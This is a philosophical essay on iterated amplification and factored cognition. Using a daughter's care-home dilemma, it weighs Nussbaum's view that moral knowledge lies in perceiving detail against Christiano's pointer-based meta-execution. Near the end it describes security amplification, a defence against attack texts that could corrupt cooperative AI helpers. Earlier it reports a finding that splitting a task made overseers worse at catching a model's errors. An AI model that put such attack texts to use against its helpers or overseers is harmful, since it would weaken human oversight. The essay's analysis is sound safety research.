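# What is lost when a moral situation is summarized into text subquestions

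## How a situation becomes a set of written questions

Amplification is a proposal from AI safety research for getting better answers from a judge, human or machine. The judge splits a hard question into smaller written questions, gives each one to a separate helper, which may be a copy of the judge or an assistant, and combines the answers. Helpers may split their own questions the same way, so one question can grow into a large tree. The worked examples in the literature are mostly technical or administrative, but some of its writers also hoped that such a process could settle what ought to be done. Moral questions like these usually arise from a situation with people and a history, and a helper far down the tree has no information about that situation beyond the text it receives.

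### One judge and many copies

*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit Ought, starts from a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as able and willing as the original and also has fifteen minutes, but works so quickly that its answer comes back at once. If every copy also gets 100 copies of its own, there are 10,000 helpers two levels down and a million three levels down, and none of them works for more than fifteen minutes. In a May 2018 talk, Ought treated it as an open question whether such an arrangement could match one person who thinks for a long time.

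In the design that Ought presented there, each helper has a separate workspace, or node, where they see one question, can make notes and send out subquestions, and eventually reply. Each person divides a budget among their subquestions, which keeps the tree to a manageable size. A node receives only its question and the answers to its subquestions. Ought wanted this isolation because if nobody carries unrecorded thoughts from one step to the next, all of the reasoning is in writing and a machine can learn to imitate it. A bad outcome would then require a series of steps that people had endorsed, which Ought called far from a guarantee but a much better starting point.

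Nobody can employ a million people to answer one question, so the second half of the proposal is to train a model to imitate the whole tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the human expert *H* and the model *X*. *H* receives a question *Q* and writes a subquestion *Q*₁, and *X* returns an answer *A*₁. After *k* such exchanges, *H* writes a final answer *A*. The episode is recorded as (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Qₖ*, *Aₖ*, *A*), and *X* learns to predict *A* from *Q* without the steps in between. When *X* improves slightly, *H* can use it to produce slightly better answers, which then train the next *X*. If every question splits in two, *n* rounds bring *X* towards the answers of a tree with roughly 2ⁿ nodes, but only one model has to be run. The trained *X* does not reproduce the tree and may reach its answers by a quite different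 route, but it learned those answers from the tree. If some consideration never affects the tree's answers, *X* cannot learn it from this training.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a human. *X* learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. So the training loop works, at least when a correct way of splitting the problem exists and has already been written down. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split the questions they care about.

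Questions are split into subquestions because some are too large for one person to judge. To train a model, someone has to tell good output from bad, and no single person can understand a proposed economic policy or the security of a large computer network well enough to do that. The usual solution is an easily measured proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that optimises hard for the proxy may learn to produce output that only looks good. Amplification would replace the proxy with many judgments small enough for people to make. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the method's two assumptions: a person who cannot do the whole task can still identify its parts, and can do the smallest parts unaided.

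Breaking a practical question into subquestions can raise moral ones. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Its main branches cover usefulness, cost and risk, and a node further down covers which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. Whoever combines the answers has to decide how to weigh one benefit against another and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that *X*, the model being trained, will learn these value judgments along with everything else.

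A related essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, puts the moral question at the top of the tree. It imagines a function *J* that returns the right answer to any question, and a machine that computes *J*("What should the machine do?") and then does it. The right answer here is whatever a person would write after a few days' thought if they could also consult their own considered judgment on every related question. *R*[*J*] denotes the answers the person gives when they can consult *J*. When *J* = *R*[*J*], further reflection changes nothing, and the essay calls this state "reflective equilibrium", a term from philosophy. The essay raises the obvious objection that a four-year-old with the same apparatus would still have a four-year-old's opinions on political economy, and that adults may be no better placed. It replies that adults, unlike small children, know to ask how they should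 approach a question.

People already ask AI such questions, though without a tree of subquestions. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6% of these, users asked for personal guidance, typically in the form "Should I…?", on matters that included relationships, parenting and ethics. One user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A helper that saw only the messages and the question could not have known about those thoughts.

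### The daughter's question

Suppose a daughter asks whether to move her widowed father, who has early dementia, into a care home. She writes several pages. Call this the full account: the longest available telling, before anyone has shortened it. (It is already one-sided, since nobody has asked the father or the brother for theirs.) Much of it would fit thousands of families. Some of it consists of particulars, concrete details of these people and their history, and four of them will matter here:

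- When she raised the move, her father said "do whatever is easiest for you".
- He still lays a place at the table for his late wife.
- She promised her mother that she would keep him at home.
- Her brother once offered to move in with their father, and the family laughed at him.

Someone now has to turn the pages into a root question. A competent version might read: "A widowed man with early dementia lives alone. His daughter promised her late mother that she would keep him at home. He has told her to do whatever is easiest for her. May she move him into a care home?" The node that receives this question splits it into three subquestions about what the father wants, what the risks are, and what the daughter owes.

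| Subquestion | Text the node receives | Answer it returns |
|---|---|---|
| What he wants | "A widowed man with early dementia has told his daughter to do whatever is easiest for her about a care home. Does he want to stay where he is?" | "He has no firm preference and leaves the choice to her." |
| What the risks are | "A man with early dementia lives alone. What are the risks if he stays, and if he moves into a care home?" | "At home, falls and missed medicines, and these will get worse. In a care home, distress in the first months." |
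| What she owes | "A woman promised her late mother to keep her father at home. He now has early dementia. Does the promise bind her?" | "It counts for something, but not if keeping it puts him in danger." |

The root node takes the right-hand column as input and outputs that she may, because he does not mind, home is becoming dangerous, and danger overrides the promise.

Each text in the middle column is a one-way summary, a shortened account for a node that cannot ask for more. Every answer is sensible given the text that prompted it, so someone searching the record for the bad step, as Ought hoped an overseer could, would not find one. Yet a friend who had read the daughter's pages might well hesitate, because of details that the summaries left out at three different places.

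Whoever worded the root question left out two of these details, the place at the table and the brother's offer. There was a reason for each cut, since the place at the table looks like incidental detail and the offer looks like an old family story. But the offer bears on whether the choice is really between living alone and a care home, and the root question presents no other option. Answers further down the tree can't take the offer into account, because no node mentions the brother.

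Splitting the question also causes losses, because a detail can stay in the tree without reaching the node that needs it. The helper working on what the father wants sees his remark, "whatever is easiest for you," but not the promise. If the father knows about the promise, he may be releasing his daughter from it. He may also badly want to stay but not be able to bear being a burden. The helper working on what the daughter owes sees the promise but not the remark, and so never considers whether the father has released her. OpenAI's network security example guards against this by including one subquestion about attacks on the servers, another about attacks on the routers, and a third about how the two might interact. The daughter's tree could have such a node too, but somebody would have to suspect the interaction before writing the question. And if the place at the table had survived the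 first cut, whoever split the question would have had to file it either under risks, as a sign of confusion, or under what the father wants, as a sign of what the house means to him.

The remaining losses happen as answers are passed back up the tree. The first helper may well have thought the father's remark sounded like politeness, but left that out to keep the answer to one sentence. Ought's examples kept questions and answers to a sentence or two. Ought expected the right length to be somewhat greater, but it also saw advantages in short messages, which are easier to automate and less vulnerable to certain attacks. In a deep tree, helpers shorten the answers again at every level. If each rewrite kept a given detail nine times out of ten, the detail would survive five rewrites about 59% of the time.

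None of this proves the verdict wrong, since she may be entitled to move him on the full account too. But a detail is morally relevant if it should affect what we judge right, or why, or how the act should be done, and the last of these is easy to forget. The tree outputs only "yes", while a friend who agreed might also tell her to speak to her brother first and to find a home where her father can go on laying two places.

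### Delegation between agents today

Present-day AI agents pass work to one another in a similar way. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, describes "subagents", which are separate instances of a model that take on part of a job. A subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation or the files that the main agent has read, and works from a message in which the main agent summarises the task. It returns only a summary. Subagents can start other subagents, by default up to three layers deep. In its companion guide for developers, Anthropic warns that the prompt is the only content a developer passes from parent to subagent, so it must include any decision the subagent needs. Anthropic adds that the parent may summarise the subagent's report again in its own reply. In a 2025 article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic described a similar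 research system, in which a lead agent splits the query and gives each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries.

The resemblance is limited, because Anthropic offers subagents to save space and time on tasks like searching through code, and most of them can open files for themselves. One kind of subagent, called a fork, inherits the entire conversation. Anthropic recommends it where any other kind would need too much background to be useful, which acknowledges that some tasks can't be summarised adequately. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method closer to the amplification tree, in which a model treats a long text as something outside itself, to search and divide up, and calls itself on the pieces. The model handled texts more than ten times longer than it could otherwise have read.

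It is less clear how well splitting serves human judges. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme in which a model divides a task, fills in the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Across 3,957 items, the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it. But on the items that the model got wrong on its own, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so people who worked within the model's division of the task were worse at catching its mistakes. The comparison is observational and cannot separate the effect of the splitting from that of the answers the model filled in, which covered 96% of the parts on one of the datasets.

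Three views lead to different judgments of the daughter's case. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that moral knowledge lies in the perception of fine detail, and that a summary destroys it. Defenders of amplification reply that a helper who needs a detail can go back for it, for instance by following a pointer, a reference that opens the original text. Others think that leaving out particulars often improves judgment, in which case it may have been right to leave the table and the brother out of the tree.

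The 59% above assumed that details drop out at random. If they do, an easy remedy is to have the question worded three times independently, since all three trees will lose the same detail only about 7% of the time. If the same kinds of detail go missing no matter who words the question, a hundred trees will be no better than one. It therefore matters whether the loss is accidental and repairable, or predictable and built into the practice of turning a situation into written questions.

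## Nussbaum's case that a summary destroys moral knowledge

Martha Nussbaum's work on Aristotle and the novel gives a reason to think that the losses in the daughter's tree are inherent. In the mid-1980s, she argued against the idea that a person can act well by applying general principles settled in advance. She made this argument in "The Discernment of Perception", in "Finely Aware and Richly Responsible" (1985), an essay on Henry James, and in a chapter of *The Fragility of Goodness* on why practical deliberation is not a science. She later collected both essays in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She does not discuss helpers who pass shortened accounts to one another, so applying her argument to them takes an extra step.

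### From general rules to shortened accounts

Nussbaum's central term is "perception", the ability to pick out and respond to the features of one's situation that matter. She takes the idea from Aristotle, who wrote that in ethics "judgment depends on perception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that this makes Aristotle the forefather of particularism, a family of views that give moral principles a much smaller role than most theories do. Nussbaum thinks practical wisdom is largely a trained skill of perceiving, more like a doctor's skill at examining a patient than like proving a theorem in geometry.

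Benjamin Hole's *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular* sets out her argument against relying on principles in three steps. A principle has authority only if it is correct, it is correct only if it gets particular cases right, and no principle meant to cover many different cases can get them all right to a high degree. So when a principle conflicts with a careful perception of the case, the principle should give way. Nussbaum therefore treats principles as summaries of good past judgments, which people can use as rules of thumb and should be ready to revise. She borrows Aristotle's image of builders on Lesbos who measured curved stone with a metal strip that bent to the stone's shape. Her argument depends most on the third step, which is itself a generalisation that she supports with examples, not with a proof.

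A helper's answer to a subquestion is in effect a rule, even though the subquestion describes only one case, because it applies to every case that could be summarized in the same words. Two families' accounts might both be shortened to "He has told her to do whatever is easiest for her." One father may have released his daughter from her promise, while the other may be desperate to stay and too proud to say so. The helper sees only the summary and has to give both families the same answer, however wise the helper is. If the right answers differ, the helper is wrong about at least one of the families. Nussbaum's argument about rules therefore applies to answers based on summaries.

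Nussbaum also distinguishes general rules from universal ones, which philosophers often confuse. A general rule covers many cases because its terms are not very concrete. A universal rule applies to every case of a certain kind, but that kind may be so detailed that it includes hardly any cases. Adding detail to a subquestion makes it more concrete, so fewer families fit the description. If generality were the only problem, longer texts would solve it.

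### Three reasons for putting the particular first

Situations have features that no rule was written to cover. Nussbaum compares moral judgment to medical diagnosis, where a doctor who could only look up symptoms would be a poor one, because some are not in the textbook. In the daughter's case, her brother's offer to move in is such a feature. People who advise families on care homes know to look for things such as health, safety, money, the parent's wishes and any promises. A person with that list in mind will keep the promise and the father's remark when wording the root question, but will probably leave out the brother, because an offer that the family once laughed at fits none of the headings. If Nussbaum is right, summaries will mainly lose what is unusual about a case, and three people who had learned the same list would probably all leave out the brother.

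A second reason is that the importance of a feature depends on what surrounds it. In Aristotle's example, the right amount of food for Milo the wrestler depends on his size, his training and whether he has a match the next day. The moral weight of "do whatever is easiest for you" also depends on context. It may be the father's way of releasing his daughter when considered with the promise, or a way of hiding how much he wants to stay when considered with the place he still lays for his wife. Jonathan Dancy has built a general theory of reasons on this kind of dependence, and John McDowell has argued that no set of rules can codify virtue. Splitting the daughter's question separated the remark from the promise, and an account with more particulars offers many more chances to make that mistake, since four particulars make six pairs and forty make 780, not counting larger combinations.

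Nussbaum's remaining reason is that a person we love cannot be exchanged for another who fits the same description. Her example is Maggie Verver, the heroine of James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, and Maggie's father Adam. If Adam were replaced with a copy who had all his describable qualities, Maggie would still have lost something, because she loves him and not a set of qualities. Nussbaum admits that this is mysterious. It fits with her view that values differ in kind and have no common measure. If pleasure were the only value, people would matter only as places where pleasure occurs, and one helper could report an amount of it to another without leaving anything out. Nussbaum replies that even the pleasure of an absorbing book differs in kind from that of a good meal. Hole notes that a sceptic may find this question-begging, and that Nussbaum offers it as an initial reason, not a decisive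 argument.

In the daughter's tree, the helpers read about "a widowed man with early dementia". One of them might reason that staff in a home can give him as much company as his daughter does. That assumes anyone can supply the company he needs, which is an odd thing to believe about a man who lays a place for one particular woman who has died. But it isn't clear that a longer text would help. The copy of Adam would fit even the longest description as well as Adam does, and the daughter's own pages can also only describe her father. So the point about irreplaceable people is a reason not to treat them as interchangeable when weighing a decision, but it gives no special reason to prefer a long account to a short one.

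### The parting in *The Golden Bowl*

Maggie Verver is the daughter of a rich American art collector. She marries an Italian prince, Amerigo, and encourages her widowed father to marry her friend Charlotte, without knowing that Charlotte and the prince were once lovers. Father and daughter go on spending most of their time together, and the other two resume their affair. When Maggie finds out, she works to separate the two couples without exposing anyone, although this means losing her father.

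Nussbaum examines a scene set in the park of a country house. Maggie talks to Adam about her love for her husband. Neither mentions the affair, and James never makes clear how much Adam knows. Adam then remarks, half joking, that her talk makes him want to take Charlotte back to American City, his home in the United States, and that it would serve Maggie right. Both understand what he is offering. They embrace without crying.

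A one-line summary of the scene would be that a father agrees to move abroad with his wife so that his daughter's marriage can recover. Nussbaum writes that pretending to paraphrase the scene without losing its moral quality would undermine her argument, and she asks readers to treat the whole novel as quoted. The table lists some flat paraphrases and what they leave out.

| Flat paraphrase | What it leaves out |
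|---|---|
| Adam accepts that his daughter is a grown woman with a sexual life of her own. | He pictures her as a creature floating and shining in a warm sea, safe among its dangers. He admires what he pictures, and does not resent it. |
| Maggie accepts her father's sacrifice. | She sees him as a great man and not as someone she has beaten, so she can accept without pitying him. |
| They agree to live apart. | He makes the move sound like his own whim, and she lets him. |

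Nussbaum considers replacing Adam's picture with a plainer sentence, such as that he thought of his daughter as an autonomous being, or even as a sea creature. She finds that each replacement loses the warmth and clarity that help make the original thought admirable. In her view, a person could know every fact in the left-hand column without knowing what Adam knows.

This reading contains three claims with different consequences for a tree of helpers. One is that the detail changes the verdict. *The Golden Bowl* gives little support for that, since an adviser who knew only the one-line version could easily have recommended that the couples live apart. Aoudjit makes a similar objection in a 1995 review of *Love's Knowledge*. He argues that if Maggie acts morally, it is because she forgives her husband or restores two marriages, and either way she is following established rules. He adds that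 her tact might be mere hypocrisy.

The claim that the detail changes how the act must be done to be right has much better support. If Maggie had asked her father to leave, or if he had announced that he was leaving to save her marriage, the couples would have ended up just as far apart. But he would have lost some dignity, and she would have had to live with having sent him away. Neither "Let your father go" nor the bare "yes" from the other daughter's tree contains any guidance on how to avoid this. Someone could add a subquestion about how to handle the move, but the helper who received it would need the particulars that the root question dropped.

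Nussbaum's boldest claim is that grasping the detail is a moral achievement in its own right. When Adam sees his daughter clearly and without resentment, he is already doing something for her, whatever he decides afterwards. If that is right, it limits what anyone can delegate. A daughter may owe her father her own close attention, and getting a correct answer from helpers would not give him that. This would be true even if the helpers had read every word she wrote and made no mistakes. The argument is about who should do the thinking, so someone who only wants to know whether a tree reaches the right verdict can set it aside.

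Nussbaum thinks others can still learn from Maggie. She rejects the rule that all daughters should treat their fathers as Maggie treats Adam here, because most fathers are not like Adam and would find such treatment baffling. A better rule would be to attend to one's father's character, and to the history one shares with him, as closely as Maggie does. Anyone can adopt that rule, but they still have to look at their own father to find out what it requires.

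Nussbaum also concedes that perception needs guidance. Maggie comes to the conversation with obligations as a daughter and a wife, and these limit how she may act on what she sees. In the longer version of "Finely Aware", Nussbaum illustrates the point with Fanny and Bob Assingham, a married couple who discuss the other characters' affairs. Fanny notices a great deal but tends to drift towards whichever interpretation is most interesting. Bob notices little but keeps to plain rules, so they do better together than either would alone.

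Nussbaum (2003), in *Literature and Ethical Theory*, goes further and defends moral theory against philosophers who want novels to replace it. She argues that everyday thinking is already full of half-baked theories picked up from economics, religion or convention, and that it takes an explicit theory to expose the bad ones. People also bend their judgment in their own favour, and a principle stated in advance makes this harder to do unnoticed. R. M. Hare and Onora O'Neill emphasize this danger much more than she does. The daughter has an obvious interest in believing that her father doesn't mind, so a helper who knew nothing about her and considered only what people owe to the dead might be a useful check. Nussbaum's view allows for such a helper, provided that the final judgment also fits the particulars of the case.

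### Noticing before judging

A tree of subquestions starts with a question, and whoever asks it must already have noticed that there is something to ask. In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), the philosopher Lawrence Blum shows how a person can fail to notice. Two passengers, John and Joan, are sitting on a subway train. Some people have to stand, including a woman with two heavy shopping bags. Joan sees that the woman is uncomfortable, while John sees only that she is standing with bags.

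John need not be selfish. If someone told him that the woman was struggling, he might offer her his seat at once. He may hold the right principles and be good at applying them, but he sees nothing to apply them to. As Blum puts it, unless people see the moral character of a situation, their principles and skill at deliberation "may be for naught". Blum thinks the difference between people who notice and people who miss is among the most important moral differences. He argues that moral philosophers have neglected it because they concentrate on choice and on rules for action.

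John would never put a question about the woman to a tree, since as far as he knew nothing had happened. He could write an account of his journey that mentioned her and her bags without factual error and still left out the one thing that mattered. Even a full account can contain only what the teller noticed. The daughter asked about a care home, not whether the family had treated her brother badly, and his offer is in her pages only because she happened to remember the joke. She may not have recorded her father's tone of voice. Nussbaum agrees with the philosopher Cora Diamond that gestures, manners and turns of speech can be morally expressive, and that philosophers who assume the facts of a case are obvious leave out the work of describing it truthfully.

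These failures to notice may follow a pattern. Toribio (2024) explains people's insensitivity to wrongness through attention, specifically how accessible different information is to them when they perceive and think, and connects this with implicit bias. If she is right, a teller's blind spots will shape every account they write, and more careful summarising won't remove them. This problem isn't specific to trees, since a wise friend who heard John's story over dinner would know no more about the woman than a helper who read it. If the friend has any advantage, it would come from asking John how she looked.

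### Whether moral perception is a kind of inference

Nussbaum describes moral perception as non-inferential, meaning that people do not reason their way to it from premises. Hole argues that this leaves her with a dilemma, which he illustrates with Milo, a wrestler in training, choosing food at a buffet. Milo might simply see that the white meat is the right thing for him to eat. Or he might infer this from a principle, that a wrestler in training should eat a certain kind of food, and the observation that this meat is food of that kind. With practice, he would infer it so quickly that it felt like seeing.

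Hole objects that if Milo simply sees the right choice, Nussbaum has not explained why his seeing counts as knowledge. Another man might look at the same buffet and see that the doughnut is the right choice, and neither would have a principled way to criticise the other. Milo also seems to need some principle to know where to look. Without principles, it is also hard to see how anyone could teach morality. An adult who catches a child taking a flower from a neighbour's garden says that stealing is wrong, because the child needs something to apply next time.

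If Milo is drawing an inference, these problems ease, but then he grasps the principle and the particular together, and the particular no longer comes first. Utilitarians and Kantians also apply their principles to particulars, so on this reading Nussbaum would only be advising everyone to pay attention. Hole recommends that she accept this, because she could keep her wider views about practical wisdom and literature.

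The best reply is that the first option is less mysterious than Hole suggests. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, compares perceiving a wrong with perceiving an emotion. People can see from a friend's face and voice that she is upset without first listing the signs and inferring it from them. Their perception depends on those signs, and if someone doubts it, they can point to the signs and look again. On this model, Milo and the other man would have plenty to discuss, starting with what each of them has to do tomorrow. As for relativism, Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, argues that people everywhere have to deal with the same areas of life, such as fear and bodily appetite, so two societies that disagree about courage are disagreeing about the same thing. Hole allows that knowledge of principles may also ultimately rest on intuition, though he thinks this would be less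 damaging.

Some writers sympathetic to the particular do not want to rely on perception. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, warns that the metaphor of perception can make moral knowledge look like a series of separate items that we simply receive from the world. He examines an alternative that centers on judgment.

If moral perception is inference from principles, then the principles indicate which facts matter, and someone could in theory list those facts and make sure that every subquestion in a tree of helpers included them. If moral perception is not inference, no such list exists and the loss is much harder to prevent.

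Even on Hole's preferred view, the list would be hard to write, as one of his own examples shows. A wife cooks a terrible dinner and asks her spouse whether it was good. The spouse wants to be both honest and kind, and manages it by noticing a side dish that deserves a compliment and that the cook is particularly proud of. Both principles were available in advance, but the spouse had to notice the side dish in the moment, and nobody summarising the problem as "My wife's dinner was awful and she has asked me about it" would think to include it. A helper who read that sentence would see a choice between a hurtful truth and a lie, just as the helpers in the daughter's tree saw a choice between living alone and a care home. So Nussbaum can give up the claim that particulars always come before principles and still keep most of her case against short summaries.

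Hole identifies a real exception. Some acts, such as torturing someone for fun, seem wrong in any circumstances, and he doubts that Nussbaum can say so if particulars always decide the verdict. If such acts exist, one general feature is enough to make them wrong, and a single sentence can convey that. Nussbaum's case is strongest where several legitimate considerations conflict, as they do for the daughter.

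### Maitzen's objection to James

The literary scholar Rohan Maitzen accepts that a novel's form carries moral content, but in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch* (2006) she objects to Nussbaum's choice of Henry James. She calls the kind of attention James models "elitist, exclusionary, and morally inert".

Maitzen argues that James's method is exclusionary because few people can follow the late novels, whose difficulty even admirers stress. Nussbaum says such novels bring author and readers together as friends, but she also says *The Golden Bowl* makes readers feel how inadequate their own attention is. Maitzen thinks most of them will conclude that the author considers himself their superior. James's narrator also conceals his control by rarely commenting and keeping to what particular characters perceive, so readers cannot easily tell what he has withheld or find the information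 they would need to judge for themselves. Maitzen also calls the method inert, because seeing more and more of a situation does not amount to deciding anything. Critics have argued for a century about who is in the right in *The Golden Bowl*, and she thinks James's method prevents them from settling it.

Nussbaum can answer part of this. Maggie does act, and by the end of the novel she has broken up one household and saved another. Nussbaum also stresses that attention includes knowing when to stop. In a later scene, Maggie stops watching her husband and hides her face so that she won't see his distress. Nussbaum calls this a merciful closing of the eyes and counts it as part of loving him well. She has less of an answer on the difficulty of the prose, although she says she is speaking only of a few works she loves and others that may resemble them.

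The charge of inertness has some force against Nussbaum's view as a guide for helpers with limited time, such as those in Ought's scheme, who each have fifteen minutes. If any detail might matter, a helper has no obvious point to stop reading and answer. Nussbaum would reply that a person of practical wisdom can tell when they have seen enough. That may be true, but no one could write it into a subquestion as an instruction.

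Maitzen's alternative is George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, whose narrator comments openly on the characters and relates them to other lives. In the Prelude, the narrator recalls Saint Theresa of Avila, who as a small girl set out with her brother to seek martyrdom until their uncles turned them back. The narrator then considers the many women who have had Theresa's ardour but no comparable outlet for it. General reflection appears beside concrete detail, and Maitzen finds that the commentary illuminates the story without simplifying it. If she is right, general statements need not destroy moral knowledge and can help readers see what a detail means, at least when the text includes that detail.

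In arguing her case, Maitzen acknowledges that it is hard to convey a long novel's outlook without quoting all of it. She then prints all three paragraphs of the Prelude and treats them as representative of the book. She therefore trusts a short text to stand for a very long one, but Eliot wrote that text for the purpose, and Maitzen does not paraphrase it.

### Novels are text too

Nussbaum's readers know Maggie and Adam only through James's words, and James left out almost everything that such people would have said and done. If the scene in the park gives readers moral knowledge, then a selective written account can convey it. A helper who has only text may therefore still gain moral knowledge, and Nussbaum's objection cannot be to text as such.

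A description of Rethorst's *Why teaching art is teaching ethics* (2024) quotes Nussbaum's statement that the subtleties of a complex situation "must be seized in a confrontation with the situation itself". This makes better sense as a warning against formulas that people settle on before they have looked at the case. Taken literally, it would rule out learning about such subtleties from a novel, which Nussbaum believes is possible. In her 2003 essay, she grants that every way of putting experience into words, literary or philosophical, gives it a shape that it usually lacks in life, but she doesn't think this stops literature or philosophy from illuminating life.

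Nussbaum's claim still holds for short or badly chosen text. *The Golden Bowl* is hundreds of pages long, so James had space to put Adam's joke about American City beside the reasons for making it. Length alone is not enough, though, since the daughter could have filled another ten pages with her father's prescriptions. It also matters who selects the details and what they know at the time. James knew the whole story and chose details for what they would mean to a reader who had the others, while someone writing a subquestion about risks selects whatever looks like a risk.

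This claim is weaker than the one in Nussbaum's boldest passages, but researchers can test it. They can give some judges a full account and others a summary, or give different judges summaries by different writers, and compare the verdicts. Nobody could test the stronger claim inside a tree, because every helper there works from some kind of text.

A test of this sort has to allow for disagreement among people who have read the full text. Aoudjit points out that readers interpret a novel through their own experience and culture. James scholars, with all of *The Golden Bowl* available to them, have described Maggie both as an innocent girl and as a manipulative witch. So if a helper with a summary disagrees with a friend who has read everything, the disagreement alone does not prove that the summary was at fault.

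As a novelist, James could also return to an early chapter after writing the last one and add a detail he now saw was needed, but a person who words a subquestion has to choose its details before any helper has thought about it. A helper who finds something missing can do nothing about it unless the scheme lets them ask.

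## The case that details can be fetched when needed

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper on amplification, designed a scheme called meta-execution that does let helpers ask for details. A subquestion can carry references to the original text instead of a summary, and the helper who receives it decides what to read. If that works, the daughter's helpers could have looked up the place at the table and the brother's offer. Nussbaum's argument would then apply only to trees whose helpers cannot look anything up.

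### Messages, pointers and budgets

The basic unit of meta-execution is a message, which consists of text and any number of pointers. A pointer stands for another message or for a helper. A reader can see that the pointer is there, but not what it points to. Because messages can point to other messages, a tree of short messages can represent something as long as a book or a family's history.

The process starts from a tree of messages that represents the question "What should be done?" The first helper sees only the message at the top. From there, a helper can do four things:

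- open a pointer and read the message behind it;
- create a new helper and receive a pointer to them;
- send a message to a helper and see the reply;
- reply to whoever asked, which ends the helper's own work.

A message can include pointers that its sender has never opened, so one helper can pass the daughter's whole account to another without reading any of it.

Opening a pointer uses one operation, and so does sending a message. Christiano suggests giving the first helper a budget of, say, a billion operations. Anyone who sends a message must also give the recipient part of their remaining budget to use in finding an answer, and any unused operations come back with the reply. A helper who runs out must reply at once, but can explain what went wrong and request more resources.

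Christiano assumes the helpers are digital, so the scheme can copy them and keep old versions. After a helper answers a question, the scheme can send a follow-up to the version who remembers the question, or get a fresh opinion from an earlier version who has never seen it.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a simple notation for pointers. The writer of a question puts square brackets around part of it, and the next helper sees a number in place of the bracketed text. For example, "What is [300] * [5019]?" becomes "What is #1 * #2?" The helper can use the command "View #2" to see 5019 or, without viewing #1, ask someone else whether it equals 1. Without pointers, a question would have to contain all its data, so nobody could ask a helper to sort a list of a million items. A helper can instead receive the first sentence of a book with a pointer to the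 next one.

### Two routes through one subquestion

In the one-way tree, the helper who had to work out what the father wants received no information about him except a paraphrase of his remark. With pointers, the same subquestion could read: "A daughter asked her father about a care home. His exact words: [do whatever is easiest for you]. Her account of the family: [the pages she wrote]. Does he want to stay where he is?" The helper sees #1 in place of the father's words and #2 in place of the daughter's pages. Suppose two helpers receive this text and each can perform 20 operations. The table shows what each one does.

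| Route | Step | Result | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens his words | View #1 | "do whatever is easiest for you" | 19 |
| | Give a new helper 10 operations to find anything in #2 that suggests how he feels about his house | The new helper opens six pages, reports that he still lays a place there for his late wife, and returns 4 operations | 12 |
| | Reply | "He has left it to her, but he may be hiding a wish to stay. She should ask him again." | 12 |
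| Never opens them | Give a new helper 10 operations to find out whether #1 expresses a wish to stay | The new helper opens #1, answers "No", and returns 9 operations | 18 |
| | Reply | "He has expressed no wish to stay." | 18 |

The first route is the strongest version of Christiano's reply to Nussbaum. Nobody had to foresee that the place at the table would matter, because the helper read six ordinary words, thought they sounded like politeness, and looked for evidence. We would need experiments to find out how often real helpers would do this.

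On the second route, every statement is true but the answer is still misleading. The father's words were available throughout, and somebody read them, but the helper in charge received only a one-bit summary, "No", and could not reconstruct his words from it. The helper would give the same reply for any father whose remark led to "No", whether he had shrugged, changed the subject or burst into tears. Ought counts this as an advantage for other purposes, because if a helper acts without opening a pointer, a program can store the action and reuse it for everything that might lie behind that pointer. This saves a great deal of work when measuring the length of a list, where the contents make no difference. In the father's case, it turns the answer back into the kind of general rule that Nussbaum distrusts.

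Whether a helper opens a pointer depends largely on the words around it, including its label, which is itself a short summary. A helper is perhaps more likely to open a pointer labelled "his exact words" than one labelled "his reply". The subquestion doesn't mention the brother, so a helper would find his offer only if it read the pages for some other reason.

Pointers can also lead up to the questions above a helper's own. The helper who considered what the daughter owes never saw her father's remark about the promise, because the split had sent it elsewhere. Ought describes a command, "Reflect", that returns a pointer to the whole tree of questions and answers so far. A helper could use it to see what their answer is for. For example, a helper calculating an area could check which unit would be most useful to the people above them in the tree, and the helper weighing the promise could find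 the father's remark.

Some details are not in any helper's text, so the tree would have to ask the daughter herself. This is harder than questioning a digital helper, because she remembers every question and each one changes the situation. If three helpers separately asked her whether her brother had meant his offer, she might wonder why they kept asking. Ought considers giving the tree a special pointer to the outside person that helpers can't copy. A helper who passes it on loses access to it, and each message uses it up and returns a new one. Alternatively, the top question could ask what to say to her next, with a pointer to the conversation so far, and the whole tree would run again after each of her answers. Either design would let a tree question John about the woman on the subway, as a friend might.

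### Why each helper sees so little

So far, nothing prevents a helper from opening every pointer and reading the daughter's pages from start to finish. Christiano wants to prevent that for security reasons.

Christiano calls a piece of text an attack if it would make a well-meaning helper stop cooperating. It might be a clever argument for sabotaging the whole project, or a phrase that triggers a fault. Adding more helpers doesn't protect against this, because ten copies of a person who read the same argument will all be persuaded by it. A corrupted helper could also pass the text on to others. Christiano's remedy, which he calls security amplification, is to break every input into pieces too small to contain an attack. Helpers would then understand a sentence together without any of them seeing all of it. In the extreme version, pointers replace even the text of the question, and a helper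 knows it only as something like "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3".

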